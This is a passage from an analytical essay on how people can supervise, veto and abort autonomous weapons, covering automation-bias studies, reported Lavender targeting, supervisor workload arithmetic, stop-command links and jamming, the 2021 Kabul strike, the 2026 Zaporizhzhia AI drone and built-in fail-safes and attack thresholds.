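Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

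This complicates the case for training, because an introductory course could turn a sceptical novice into an overconfident user. However, the study compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge rather than training anyone, so it cannot show what a course would do. It also sampled the general public. Soldiers who practise with one system and see it fail may learn something that general knowledge of AI does not provide.

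### Experiments on supervising robots and missiles

When people intervene also depends on their experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot (not a weapon) explore four tunnels. The robot got into difficulty at a point the researchers had chosen, for instance by getting stuck in a narrow passage, and participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new destination. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour up to that moment.

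The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing once the other measured factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.10). The choice of tunnel, which determined what went wrong, had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.31).

Patience is sensible with a stuck robot because waiting a few more seconds does little harm, but the same habit could use up the whole correction window when a drone is in a 17-second dive. Novices might save more civilians by intervening early, though with more false aborts. The experiment cannot measure that trade-off, and its estimate for experts is rough because only five participants were experienced.

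Jiang and colleagues gave each person a single robot. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, describes a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and they were less aware of the situation. Performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

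Because the missiles flew themselves and needed a person only when plans changed, the result is relevant to supervisors of autonomous weapons. It does not mean that one person can safely supervise 12 drones, because the participants chose where to send missiles and did not inspect video for signs that a target was civilian.

### The disputed 20-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the military could attack, often at home and with conventional bombs. The officers said staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the person was a man. They also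 said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military criteria. The officers, however, described what people did in practice, and no independent inquiry has published records that would show how long the checks took.

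If the officers are right, this approval was a formality. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man marked because he has the same name as a militant. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and most of those errors could have passed such a check.

The weapons did not impose the 20-second limit. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours, which 20 analysts could split and finish in less than two eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 39 shifts. Commanders could have allowed the slower pace by attacking fewer people or assigning more analysts, but an operator watching a drone's final dive cannot choose to take longer.

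### How many drones one person can supervise

Suppose 40 drones are searching an area and each proposes one target every five minutes. Together they produce 8 proposals a minute. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the work adds up to:

> 8 × 20 = 160 seconds of checking per minute
>
> 160 / 60 ≈ 2.7 full-time supervisors

Three people could just about do this if the proposals were evenly spaced. In practice, several drones may find the same convoy at once, and the proposals queue up. The next table uses a standard formula for waiting times, assuming that proposals arrive at random and that checks take 20 seconds on average, with some much shorter or longer.

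| Supervisors | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | about 48 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | about 6 seconds |
| 5 | 53% | about 1.4 seconds |

Adding a fourth supervisor cuts the average wait to an eighth of what it is with three. Four is also the fewest that keeps each person below the 70% limit that Cummings and Guerlain found. These figures exclude breaks, shift changes and other duties. If a proper check takes a minute, the minimum rises from 2.7 supervisors to 8.

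A drone that needs approval to attack can circle for 48 seconds while its proposal is in the queue, using fuel and perhaps losing the target. If drones instead attack unless a supervisor vetoes it, and the dive lasts 17 seconds, a 20-second check is too slow even when the supervisor starts it immediately. Hiring more supervisors would not solve this, so the drones would have to announce their targets earlier or wait for approval.

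At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Can a veto be enough?

Officials often offer a human veto as the main assurance that an autonomous weapon is safe, which holds only if the supervisor notices nearly every wrong attack, decides to stop it and does so in time. Suppose a weapon begins 100 attacks on the wrong target and the supervisor notices 80 of them. If the supervisor decides to stop 90% of those, and 80% of these decisions come early enough, the veto prevents about 58 attacks and 42 go ahead. These percentages are invented, but not especially pessimistic. In the 1999 experiment, the students who relied on the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag.

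Defenders of human supervision reply that these are problems of design and staffing. After the Iran Air shootdown, Crowe recommended that the navy look into showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Anyone in the room could then have seen at a glance that the petty officer was wrong. For a drone, a useful display might show the best image of the target, the evidence against the label, and the seconds left for a veto. But a clearer display cannot correct false data. In Tehran, it would still have shown the wrong direction unless it also drew on a separate source, such as civilian flight data.

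Training could address the weakness that the British inquiry found in the Patriot crews. Instructors can include false alarms in exercises often enough that operators expect them, and reward trainees for stopping a bad attack. Realistic exercises can also measure how often supervisors stop wrong attacks in time. Stopping 95 of 100 would be much better evidence that the human veto works than a written rule that a person must be watching. Armed forces would need to test tired crews with a full workload, since rested volunteers who know that errors are coming will do better than a night shift in its sixth hour.

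Giving each person fewer weapons also helps, up to a point. The F-15E crew over Kosovo had only one weapon to watch and still needed nine of their last twelve seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but lacked a picture of the surrounding airspace and a habit of doubting the system.

Cummings would rely less on the supervisor and more on certification before launch. She proposes requiring rigorous tests to show that an autonomous weapon identifies targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She adds that weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets did not meet that standard in 2019 and would not soon. Certification does not settle how to handle the remaining errors, which a supervisor might still catch.

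Better displays, training and staffing can make a veto valuable when the weapon gives early notice of its target, the supervisor has independent information, and letting a target go is not dangerous. But under those conditions there is usually also time to require approval, so that a busy or sleeping supervisor delays an attack instead of failing to stop a mistaken one. The case for relying on a veto alone is strongest for weapons such as Phalanx, because an incoming missile leaves no time to get approval, whereas a drone searching a road for army trucks can normally wait for it.

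## The stop command: radio links, in-flight aborts and weapons without a link

A supervisor who decides in time to stop an attack still has to get the command to the weapon. The drone example allowed one second for this, which is more than a good radio link needs. But a jammer or a hill can delay the command until it is too late, and some weapons have no receiver for it.

### From the button to the weapon

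When the operator presses the button, the control station turns the command into a short radio message and adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. The weapon obeys only if the code is right. Without this code, an enemy who learned the message format could call off every attack. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy who sends 100 guesses a second during a ten-minute flight has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding the right one. Each message also needs a new number, or the enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it during the next attack.

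Authentication takes almost no time. A 200-bit message takes 20 milliseconds on a slow link of 10,000 bits a second, and the drone flies 60 centimetres in that time. But authentication also prevents friendly forces who don't have the key from stopping the drone. The Latvians who tracked a stray Ukrainian drone for ten minutes would have needed its key as well as a suitable transmitter.

Distance adds little delay on a direct radio link, since a signal covers 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second. It adds more when the signal goes through a communications satellite 35,800 km above the equator. The picture then takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to go back. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers more than 140 metres in that time, and processing the video adds further delay.

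Direct radio links also need a fairly clear path. Over flat ground, with heights in metres, the maximum range is roughly:

> range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√height of operator's antenna + √height of drone)

With a 10-metre antenna, an operator can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 km away. If the drone is 40 km away, the link fails once it drops below about 43 metres. In a 10-degree dive, the drone is then 247 metres from the target, which moves the point of no return from 3.2 seconds before impact to about 8. Trees and buildings can block the signal even earlier, although a second drone circling higher up can relay it.

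Jamming gets worse as the weapon approaches a defended target. Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone, and a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter is 1 km from it. Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 times as strong as the operator's. At 200 metres from the jammer, it is 2,500 times as strong. The operator's receiver is much farther from the jammer, so video may still arrive after the drone has stopped receiving commands. The operator could then watch the drone dive at an ambulance and be unable to stop it.

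A stop command, unlike video, is short enough to repeat many times. If each message has a 5% chance of getting through and the station sends 20 a second, the chance that at least one arrives is 64% after one second and 95% after three. This assumes the failures are independent, which they would not be if a jammer blocked everything for several seconds. But if the operator recognises the ambulance at 400 metres, the earlier time budget leaves only 1.1 seconds to spare, which is not enough to send for three seconds instead of one.

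The weapon can confirm that it received the command. If no confirmation arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the command or the confirmation was lost, and should keep sending the command. The weapon begins the manoeuvre, or disarms if it can, only after receiving the command.

### Which weapons can receive a stop command

A standard JDAM bomb has no receiver for commands, so the aircrew cannot stop or redirect it after dropping it. Some newer glide bombs have a data link.

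The laser-guided Hellfire missile flies towards a spot of laser light that a crew keeps on the target, so the crew can divert the missile by moving the spot. Switching off the laser is riskier, because the missile keeps flying and may land somewhere the crew did not choose. A radar-guided version of the Hellfire finishes its attack alone, so the crew cannot divert it.

The US Navy's public description of the newer Tomahawk cruise missile lists a two-way satellite link, through which operators can switch the missile to one of 15 stored alternative targets or send it new coordinates. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off an attack and start another. Because a wave-off keeps the weapon usable, an operator who is only half sure has less reason to hesitate than if aborting meant destroying it. Herrmann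 (2026) similarly argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people should be able to interrupt automation in general in a way that lets it resume, which an emergency stop does not.

Attack drones in Ukraine vary more. Pilots steer some by radio and others through a fibre-optic cable, while others fly to coordinates that people entered beforehand (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Some models are semi-autonomous, meaning that a pilot selects the target and software takes over for the last part of the flight. Designers add this function largely because the radio link tends to fail near the target, which is also where the pilot would see a mistake most clearly.

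| Weapon | How people can stop or divert it after launch | What may prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Standard JDAM bomb | They cannot | It has no receiver |
| Laser-guided Hellfire | Move the laser spot | Too little time, or no empty ground nearby |
| Newer Tomahawk | Send another target by satellite | Nobody learns of the error, or the link fails |
| Loitering munition with wave-off | Call off the dive | Jamming or a blocked signal |
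| Radio-controlled drone | Steer it away | Jamming or a blocked signal |
| Fibre-optic drone | Steer it away | A broken cable |
| Drone that locks on and finishes alone | Cancel the lock, if the design allows it | The link has already failed |
| Drone without a command antenna | They cannot | It has no receiver |

A wave-off feature advertised in a brochure may work every time on a test range without jamming but fail in combat. To judge it, a buyer would need to know how often operators tried to wave off a real attack and how often they succeeded, but neither AeroVironment nor the US military appears to publish such figures. A radio link also doesn't help if nobody learns of the error during the flight, as happened at Minab.

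### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The attack was not autonomous, since people chose the target and fired a Hellfire missile from a remotely piloted Reaper. It is relevant here because official reviews established what the video showed in the last minutes.

Three days earlier, a bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch had killed 13 American service members at the airport. General Frank McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described what followed in a briefing, published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 in the morning, a white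 Corolla stopped at a compound they linked to the group, and they followed the car for eight hours.

The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and one of his stops was its office. He was carrying water containers that the Americans mistook for explosives, according to NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023). At 4:51 in the afternoon, he backed the car into a residential courtyard. The missile hit it at 4:53. (ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* reports that drone operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, which doesn't fit these times.)

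McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, and the Americans had most of a day to discover that they were following the wrong car, but only minutes to see who was in the courtyard. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He called the child "100% not obvious", and nobody in the strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the operation, noticed. The cell had reported two men, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says that, by Said's account, four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch.

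If the missile flew for 20 seconds, like the short-range missile in the first section, those two children were visible 29 seconds before impact. Someone who spotted them at once would have had time to stop the launch, or possibly to move the laser spot after it.

The CIA was also watching the car and urgently warned that civilians were probably in the area, possibly including children in the car, but the warning came only after the launch. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three sources who said it came seconds before impact, though the Jerusalem Post notes that the exact time is unclear. No public account seems to give the missile's flight time or establish whether the crew could still have diverted it. If five seconds had remained, someone would have had to pass on the message, and the crew would have had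 to understand it and have empty ground within reach in a residential district.

Said attributed the strike to mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief. When a man at the first compound handed a computer bag to the two men from the Corolla, analysts remembered that the airport bomber had used one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the support teams operating the aircraft could give the strike cell additional context only through a secure chat. Anyone who saw a child would have had to type a message and rely on someone reading it immediately. Said found no violation of law, but recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a better check for civilians.

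Military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had died, according to documents that NationofChange describes. But officials at first said there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. When the cell reviewed its footage, it found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. McKenzie publicly acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

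### The drone-boat accident in California

In Kabul, the people who saw the children could not stop the missile. In an accident with an unarmed autonomous boat, the people who saw the problem also had no control over the boat. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing it out of a Californian harbour for a US Navy test when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he was not seriously injured.

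Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control. But the Navy first told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, without saying whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Reuters later cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the vessel's own systems and the external autonomy software.

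Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the most detailed account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the autonomy mode. In that mode, the vessel had to stay 80 metres away from everything, which was impossible while it was tied to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat overturned. For reasons that remain unclear, it then turned back towards the boat. The incident lasted three minutes.

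These accounts are consistent if the mistaken command unlocked the software and the software then followed a rule that made no sense under tow. Authentication would not have helped, because the command came from an authorised operator. The captain had the best view of what was happening but no means of taking control. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats show clearly which mode they were in. A weapon likewise needs to stop with one quick action and start only after several deliberate ones.

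### The Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026

If investigators' description is correct, nobody could have sent a stop command to the drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, and was flying in a group of about six. None of them was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

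Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. To stay on course, it could compare its camera view with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, onboard software chose the object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which developers had trained the software to recognise. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

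#### What the wreckage can prove

The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, which is why Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected they were autonomous. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a preprogrammed route would not need one either. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could call the drone back, but much weaker evidence that software chose the target.

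The drone's small Nvidia computer provides stronger evidence. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say its code showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. But the code does not show whether the software had selected a target by the time the drone hit the wall, or what that target was.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Kramer's newspaper photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. The many later news reports mostly repeat the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

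The drone's classification is also debatable. It would be semi-autonomous if the target was the petrol station, since people selected that and the software only picked the point of impact, but autonomous if the target was whichever tank or pump the software found. No one could intervene in either case, so the distinction made no difference to the people below.

#### Software that may have worked as intended

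This may not have been a misidentification. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been testing such drones against pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as against military recruitment centres. If the drone was heading for a propane tank, its recognition software may have worked as its developers intended. None of the methods for signalling doubt would have raised an alarm about a correctly identified tank.

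A stop command protects civilians only if the person who can send it wants to spare them. These three people died because the weapon failed to steer around a building. A pilot with a camera and a working link might have avoided the wall, but would then probably have flown on to the propane tanks, where an explosion could also have killed people.

People in Zaporizhzhia have to rely on physical defences. Tom's Hardware reports that the city has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, along with plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

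### The reported test near Bakhmut

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 incident in which Ukraine reportedly sent ten autonomous drones down on a field near Bakhmut, killing at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said.

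He was describing his own product, and his remark does not establish how well the drones could distinguish soldiers from anyone else. If it is accurate, civilians' safety depended almost entirely on the choice of area and on nobody walking into it after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not say whether anyone could have recalled the drones. He argues that when jamming cuts off a mission, nobody can verify what the drones saw or attacked, even afterwards. An operator might then never learn of a wrong strike, and so would have no reason to stop the next drone.

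### Why jamming encourages autonomy and prevents aborts

Armed forces want drones that can finish an attack alone because jamming stops the ones that need a pilot. Ukrainian intelligence assessed that Russia's V2U finds its way by camera for a similar reason, to depend less on satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Pilots have also become prime targets, and a drone that sends no signals is harder to detect. The jamming that makes autonomy attractive also blocks the stop command, and a drone whose designer has removed the antenna can never receive one.

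A fibre-optic cable to the drone carries both video and commands, and an enemy cannot jam it by radio. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

Another option is a receive-only radio, which would not reveal the drone's position and could receive a recall wherever jamming is weak. Suppose a drone flies 40 km at 30 m/s and jamming covers only the last 5 km. Operators could recall it during the first 19 of its 22 minutes in the air, for instance if a ceasefire begins or they learn that families are fleeing along the road it will search. If its software mistook a bus for an army truck during the final dive, they could not correct the error, because it would occur inside the jammed area and the drone sends no video.

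Even a receiver creates a risk for its owner. The computers from Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, and if a captured drone also stored its stop key unencrypted, the enemy could read it. If the whole fleet shared that key, the enemy could then call off every attack. Giving each drone its own key would limit the loss to the captured drone.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Some experts go further and tell Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is shelling a town, but much weaker when the alternative is a fibre-optic drone whose pilot can watch the target and turn away. A shell also falls roughly where a person aimed it, whereas an autonomous drone may choose its target after its operators have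 lost contact, when only its pre-launch programming can call off the attack.

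## Automatic aborts and limits built into the weapon

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues use the term "fail-safes" for stored instructions that can stop a weapon when no operator can reach it. Users adjust these instructions before launch. If the weapon malfunctions or operates outside its permitted area or time, they can make it stop, return to a chosen place or destroy itself. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon needs fail-safes most where an enemy can interfere with it, because the enemy may jam the supervisor's link.

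### What can trigger an abort

| Rule | Error it can catch | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort on low confidence | A blurred or unfamiliar object | A score that matches how often the software is right | The software gives a wrong label a high score |
| Abort when sensors disagree | A decoy, or a fault in one sensor | Sensors that fail for different reasons | The object misleads both sensors |
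| Abort when navigation is lost | Jamming, or a sudden jump in position | A sound estimate of the position error | Spoofing shifts the position slowly |
| Abort when the link is lost | None directly, but it preserves the human veto | Telling a short gap from a lasting loss | An enemy jams the link to stop valid attacks |
| Stay within a set area and time | Straying, or searching for too long | A correct position and a well-chosen area | The position is false, or civilians enter the area |
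| Check an onboard no-strike list | An attack on a listed school or hospital | A complete list and a correct position | The site is missing, or the protected object moves |

An abort rule that is too sensitive makes the weapon useless. The consistency test for satellite navigation rejects about six genuine readings in a ten-minute flight, so a drone that aborted at the first rejection would almost never reach its target. If it aborted only after three rejections in a row, the chance of a false abort during the flight would be about 0.06%, assuming the readings are independent. The actual chance would be higher because real satellite errors often last several seconds. Waiting for the third rejection also delays the abort by two seconds, or 60 metres at 30 m/s.

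Under the lost-link rule, the drone aborts whenever it loses contact, so an enemy can stop it by jamming, without the secret key needed to forge a stop command. Designers could apply the rule only until the dive begins, but then if the drone lost contact during the dive, the operator could no longer veto the strike.

### Limits of area and time

The area searched by the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon from the early 1980s, grew with time. A crew fired the missile towards a ship's estimated position. According to Work, if it found nothing there, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at top speed since the launch. For a ship travelling at 30 knots, that is a circle of about 2,400 km² after half an hour. After an hour, the circle is four times as large and, if civilian ships are evenly spread, contains four times as many of them.

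A long search is risky even in a small area, because people can move into it. If civilian vehicles enter a stretch of road at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that none arrives is 61% over five minutes but only 5% over half an hour. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want narrower target profiles and tighter limits on area for weapons that operate for longer. Article 36 notes that some small sensor-guided munitions already have to become inactive after a certain time.

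These limits work best where there are no civilians. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, lay anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships and allied submarines knew where the minefields were, protections that a weapon used on a village road would not have.

The weapon must also locate itself accurately relative to the boundary. In the earlier 2 by 2 kilometre search area, a drone whose position error has a standard deviation of 440 metres after five minutes without satellite navigation must stay about 724 metres inside an edge to be 95% sure it hasn't crossed it. That leaves a square 552 metres wide in the middle, less than 8% of the area. A spoofed drone whose software reports an accuracy of 5 metres would keep almost no margin, and could search the next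 village while its map showed it inside the boundary.

An onboard no-strike list depends on the same position estimate. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. This could stop an attack if mistyped coordinates fall on a listed hospital, or if the software mistakes an ambulance parked outside for an army truck, but the list no longer protects the ambulance once it drives away. A wrongly labelled school, like the one in Minab, may never be listed, and if the drone has no receiver, operators cannot add a shelter that opens after launch.

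Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such limits are enough for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. They accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if other controls keep civilians out of danger.

### What happens to the weapon after an abort

After an abort, the weapon still has to come down somewhere. Ukraine's stray long-range drones are the best recent evidence of what happens then, although it is not always clear what kind of system they were. According to PBS's *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*, some European officials have wondered whether they were autonomous.

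Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* reports that in May 2026 Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said his country and Ukraine had discussed a "kill switch" for drones that lose their course. A Ukrainian official told The Kyiv Independent that Kyiv was in daily contact with its Baltic allies about preventing such incidents, but would not say what measures they were considering. No one seems to have publicly confirmed that the switch has been installed.

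An automatic switch could react to jamming but might miss slow spoofing. A limit on flight time would help little. According to Military Times, some of the targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, a five-hour flight at an assumed 200 km/h. If designers allowed an extra half-hour for headwinds, a drone that missed its target could fly another 100 km, easily enough to get from the Russian port under attack in March to the Auvere power station.

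Self-destruction at the border could increase the danger on the ground. Most of the 39 Ukrainian drones that strayed into Estonia in 2026 stayed for only minutes, and only six came down there, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). If all 39 had blown themselves up on crossing the border, debris would have fallen 39 times, though some of it in Lake Peipus or Narva Bay. Defense Minister Martin Herem says in ERR News' *Defense minister* that before shooting down a drone, Estonia has to consider whether it would be safer to let it fly on and intercept it elsewhere. A self-destructing drone would need a map of empty ground and its correct position to make the same choice.

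Debris also keeps moving forward after a drone explodes. If the drone is flying level at 50 m/s at a height of 100 metres, the pieces take about 4.5 seconds to fall and, without air resistance, would land about 225 metres farther on.

Disarming the warhead avoids the explosion but leaves explosives in the wreck. Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) reports that one drone that crashed in Finland in March carried an unexploded warhead. A disarmed drone can also do damage if it lands in the wrong place. Its burning fuel could start a fire at a fuel depot, for example. In May, a drone struck a fuel depot in Latvia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026), though The Kyiv Independent says it crashed near the depot.

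### The attack threshold

To abort on low confidence, a weapon needs a threshold. Suppose a correct strike is worth *B*, a wrong one costs *C*, and breaking off the attack is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the target is valid, the expected value of attacking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive only if:

> *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good, then *C* = 20*B*, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. At a probability of 97%, attacking is worth 0.97*B* − 0.03 × 20*B* = 0.37*B*, so the weapon continues. At 90%, it is worth 0.90*B* − 0.10 × 20*B* = −1.1*B*, so the weapon aborts. The threshold would be 83% if *C* = 5*B* and 99% if *C* = 100*B*.

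The threshold changes if breaking off the attack has its own value or cost. A drone that can resume its search may find another target, and if that chance is worth 0.3*B*, the threshold rises from 95% to nearly 97%. If the target may be a missile launcher that would do damage worth 10*B* if it got away, the threshold falls to about 65%.

The rule leads to bad decisions when the software's probability is wrong. Suppose the software assigns a 97% probability to vehicles that are valid targets only 90% of the time. It calculates an expected gain of 0.37*B* per attack, but each attack actually loses 1.1*B* on average. Zhang and Su measured an error of about this size, seven percentage points, in software that finds people in thermal images.

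The error can be much larger where military vehicles are rarer than in the calibration images. If their share falls from half to 10%, an object identified as a military vehicle with 96% confidence has only about a 73% chance of being one. A stricter threshold helps only partly, since at 99% confidence the chance is still only 92%.

Many people would object to the rule even if every probability were correct. Setting *C* at 20*B* means accepting one wrong strike for every 20 correct ones, and the people who die in the wrong strike gain nothing from the others. The laws of war prohibit attacks on civilians regardless of how many valid targets a weapon also hits. The formula also leaves out bystanders, such as a family standing next to a tank that is a valid target with 99% certainty.

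Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that only people should be responsible for taking a human life, however accurate machines become. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, reply that if machines came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, banning them would mean choosing more deaths. Their argument depends on machines doing better, which nobody has yet shown.

### Can machines correct themselves faster than people?

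Trabucco and Heller, researchers at the University of Copenhagen, summarise the roboticist Ron Arkin's case for autonomous weapons. He argues that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can keep gathering information at the risk of being destroyed, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. A machine also doesn't get tired or angry, and it can combine data from more sources than a person can. Trabucco and Heller add that people under stress are prone to "ballistic decision making", or deciding without checking the consequences.

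Software can also react much faster than a person. The drone operator in the earlier example needed 12.2 seconds in total. Software can examine five frames in 0.13 seconds, has no command to send, and needs the same 3.2 seconds for the manoeuvre. It can therefore avoid the ambulance after recognising it about 100 metres away, while a person would have to recognise it at 365 metres. The ambulance covers 13 times as many pixels at 100 metres as at 365, so the software can act on a much clearer picture.

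The evidence that people identify targets badly is weaker than it looks. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War (77%). That share is high partly because few were lost in other ways, and it does not show how often crews misidentified a vehicle. They also write that nobody has systematically compared soldiers with machines, and they claim only that machines may eventually do better in some situations.

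Some autonomous weapons do not have time to wait. Phalanx protects a ship's crew, and an army short of drones may program them to attack quickly, before the enemy can destroy them.

Even when there is time for a recheck, the sensor and software that made the mistake often perform it. Suppose drones begin 100 dives at wrong targets. In 60 cases the first image was too blurred, and in the other 40 the vehicle has the features the software uses to identify an army truck, whatever the distance. If a closer look corrects 90% of the blurred cases and 10% of the others, it stops 58 attacks. Of the 42 that continue, 36 are on vehicles that the software would probably misidentify again in another recheck.

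Another kind of sensor with separately trained software would catch some of the remaining errors. If it caught 70% of them, about 13 wrong attacks would still go ahead. But suppose 20 of the 42 vehicles are old army trucks that now belong to farmers. The second sensor would also classify them as army trucks, so even if it caught 70% of the other errors, about 27 wrong attacks would go ahead.

Trabucco and Heller give a similar example, in which a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, a weapon has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. A closer view or a second sensor may help with the first three tasks, but if a tarpaulin covers the load, the weapon may never identify it, however many times it checks. They also summarise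 the objections of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could translate into code. If he is right, the weapon has no reliable test for civilian status that it could repeat.

### The cost of false aborts

Rechecking a target more often can make a weapon less safe if one view above the threshold is enough to start an attack, because each new view is another chance to make a mistake. If a bus has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold in each of 100 independent views, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Aborting if any view falls below the threshold protects the bus but also stops many correct attacks. If a real army truck has a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold in each of 20 independent views during the dive, about a third of the attacks on such trucks will end in a false abort.

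If weapons abort a fifth of their attacks on valid targets, a unit needs 25% more of them to get the same number of hits. Article 36 describes a similar trade-off in the target profile. A narrow profile can miss real targets whose sensor readings differ slightly from it, while a crude one catches more unintended targets.

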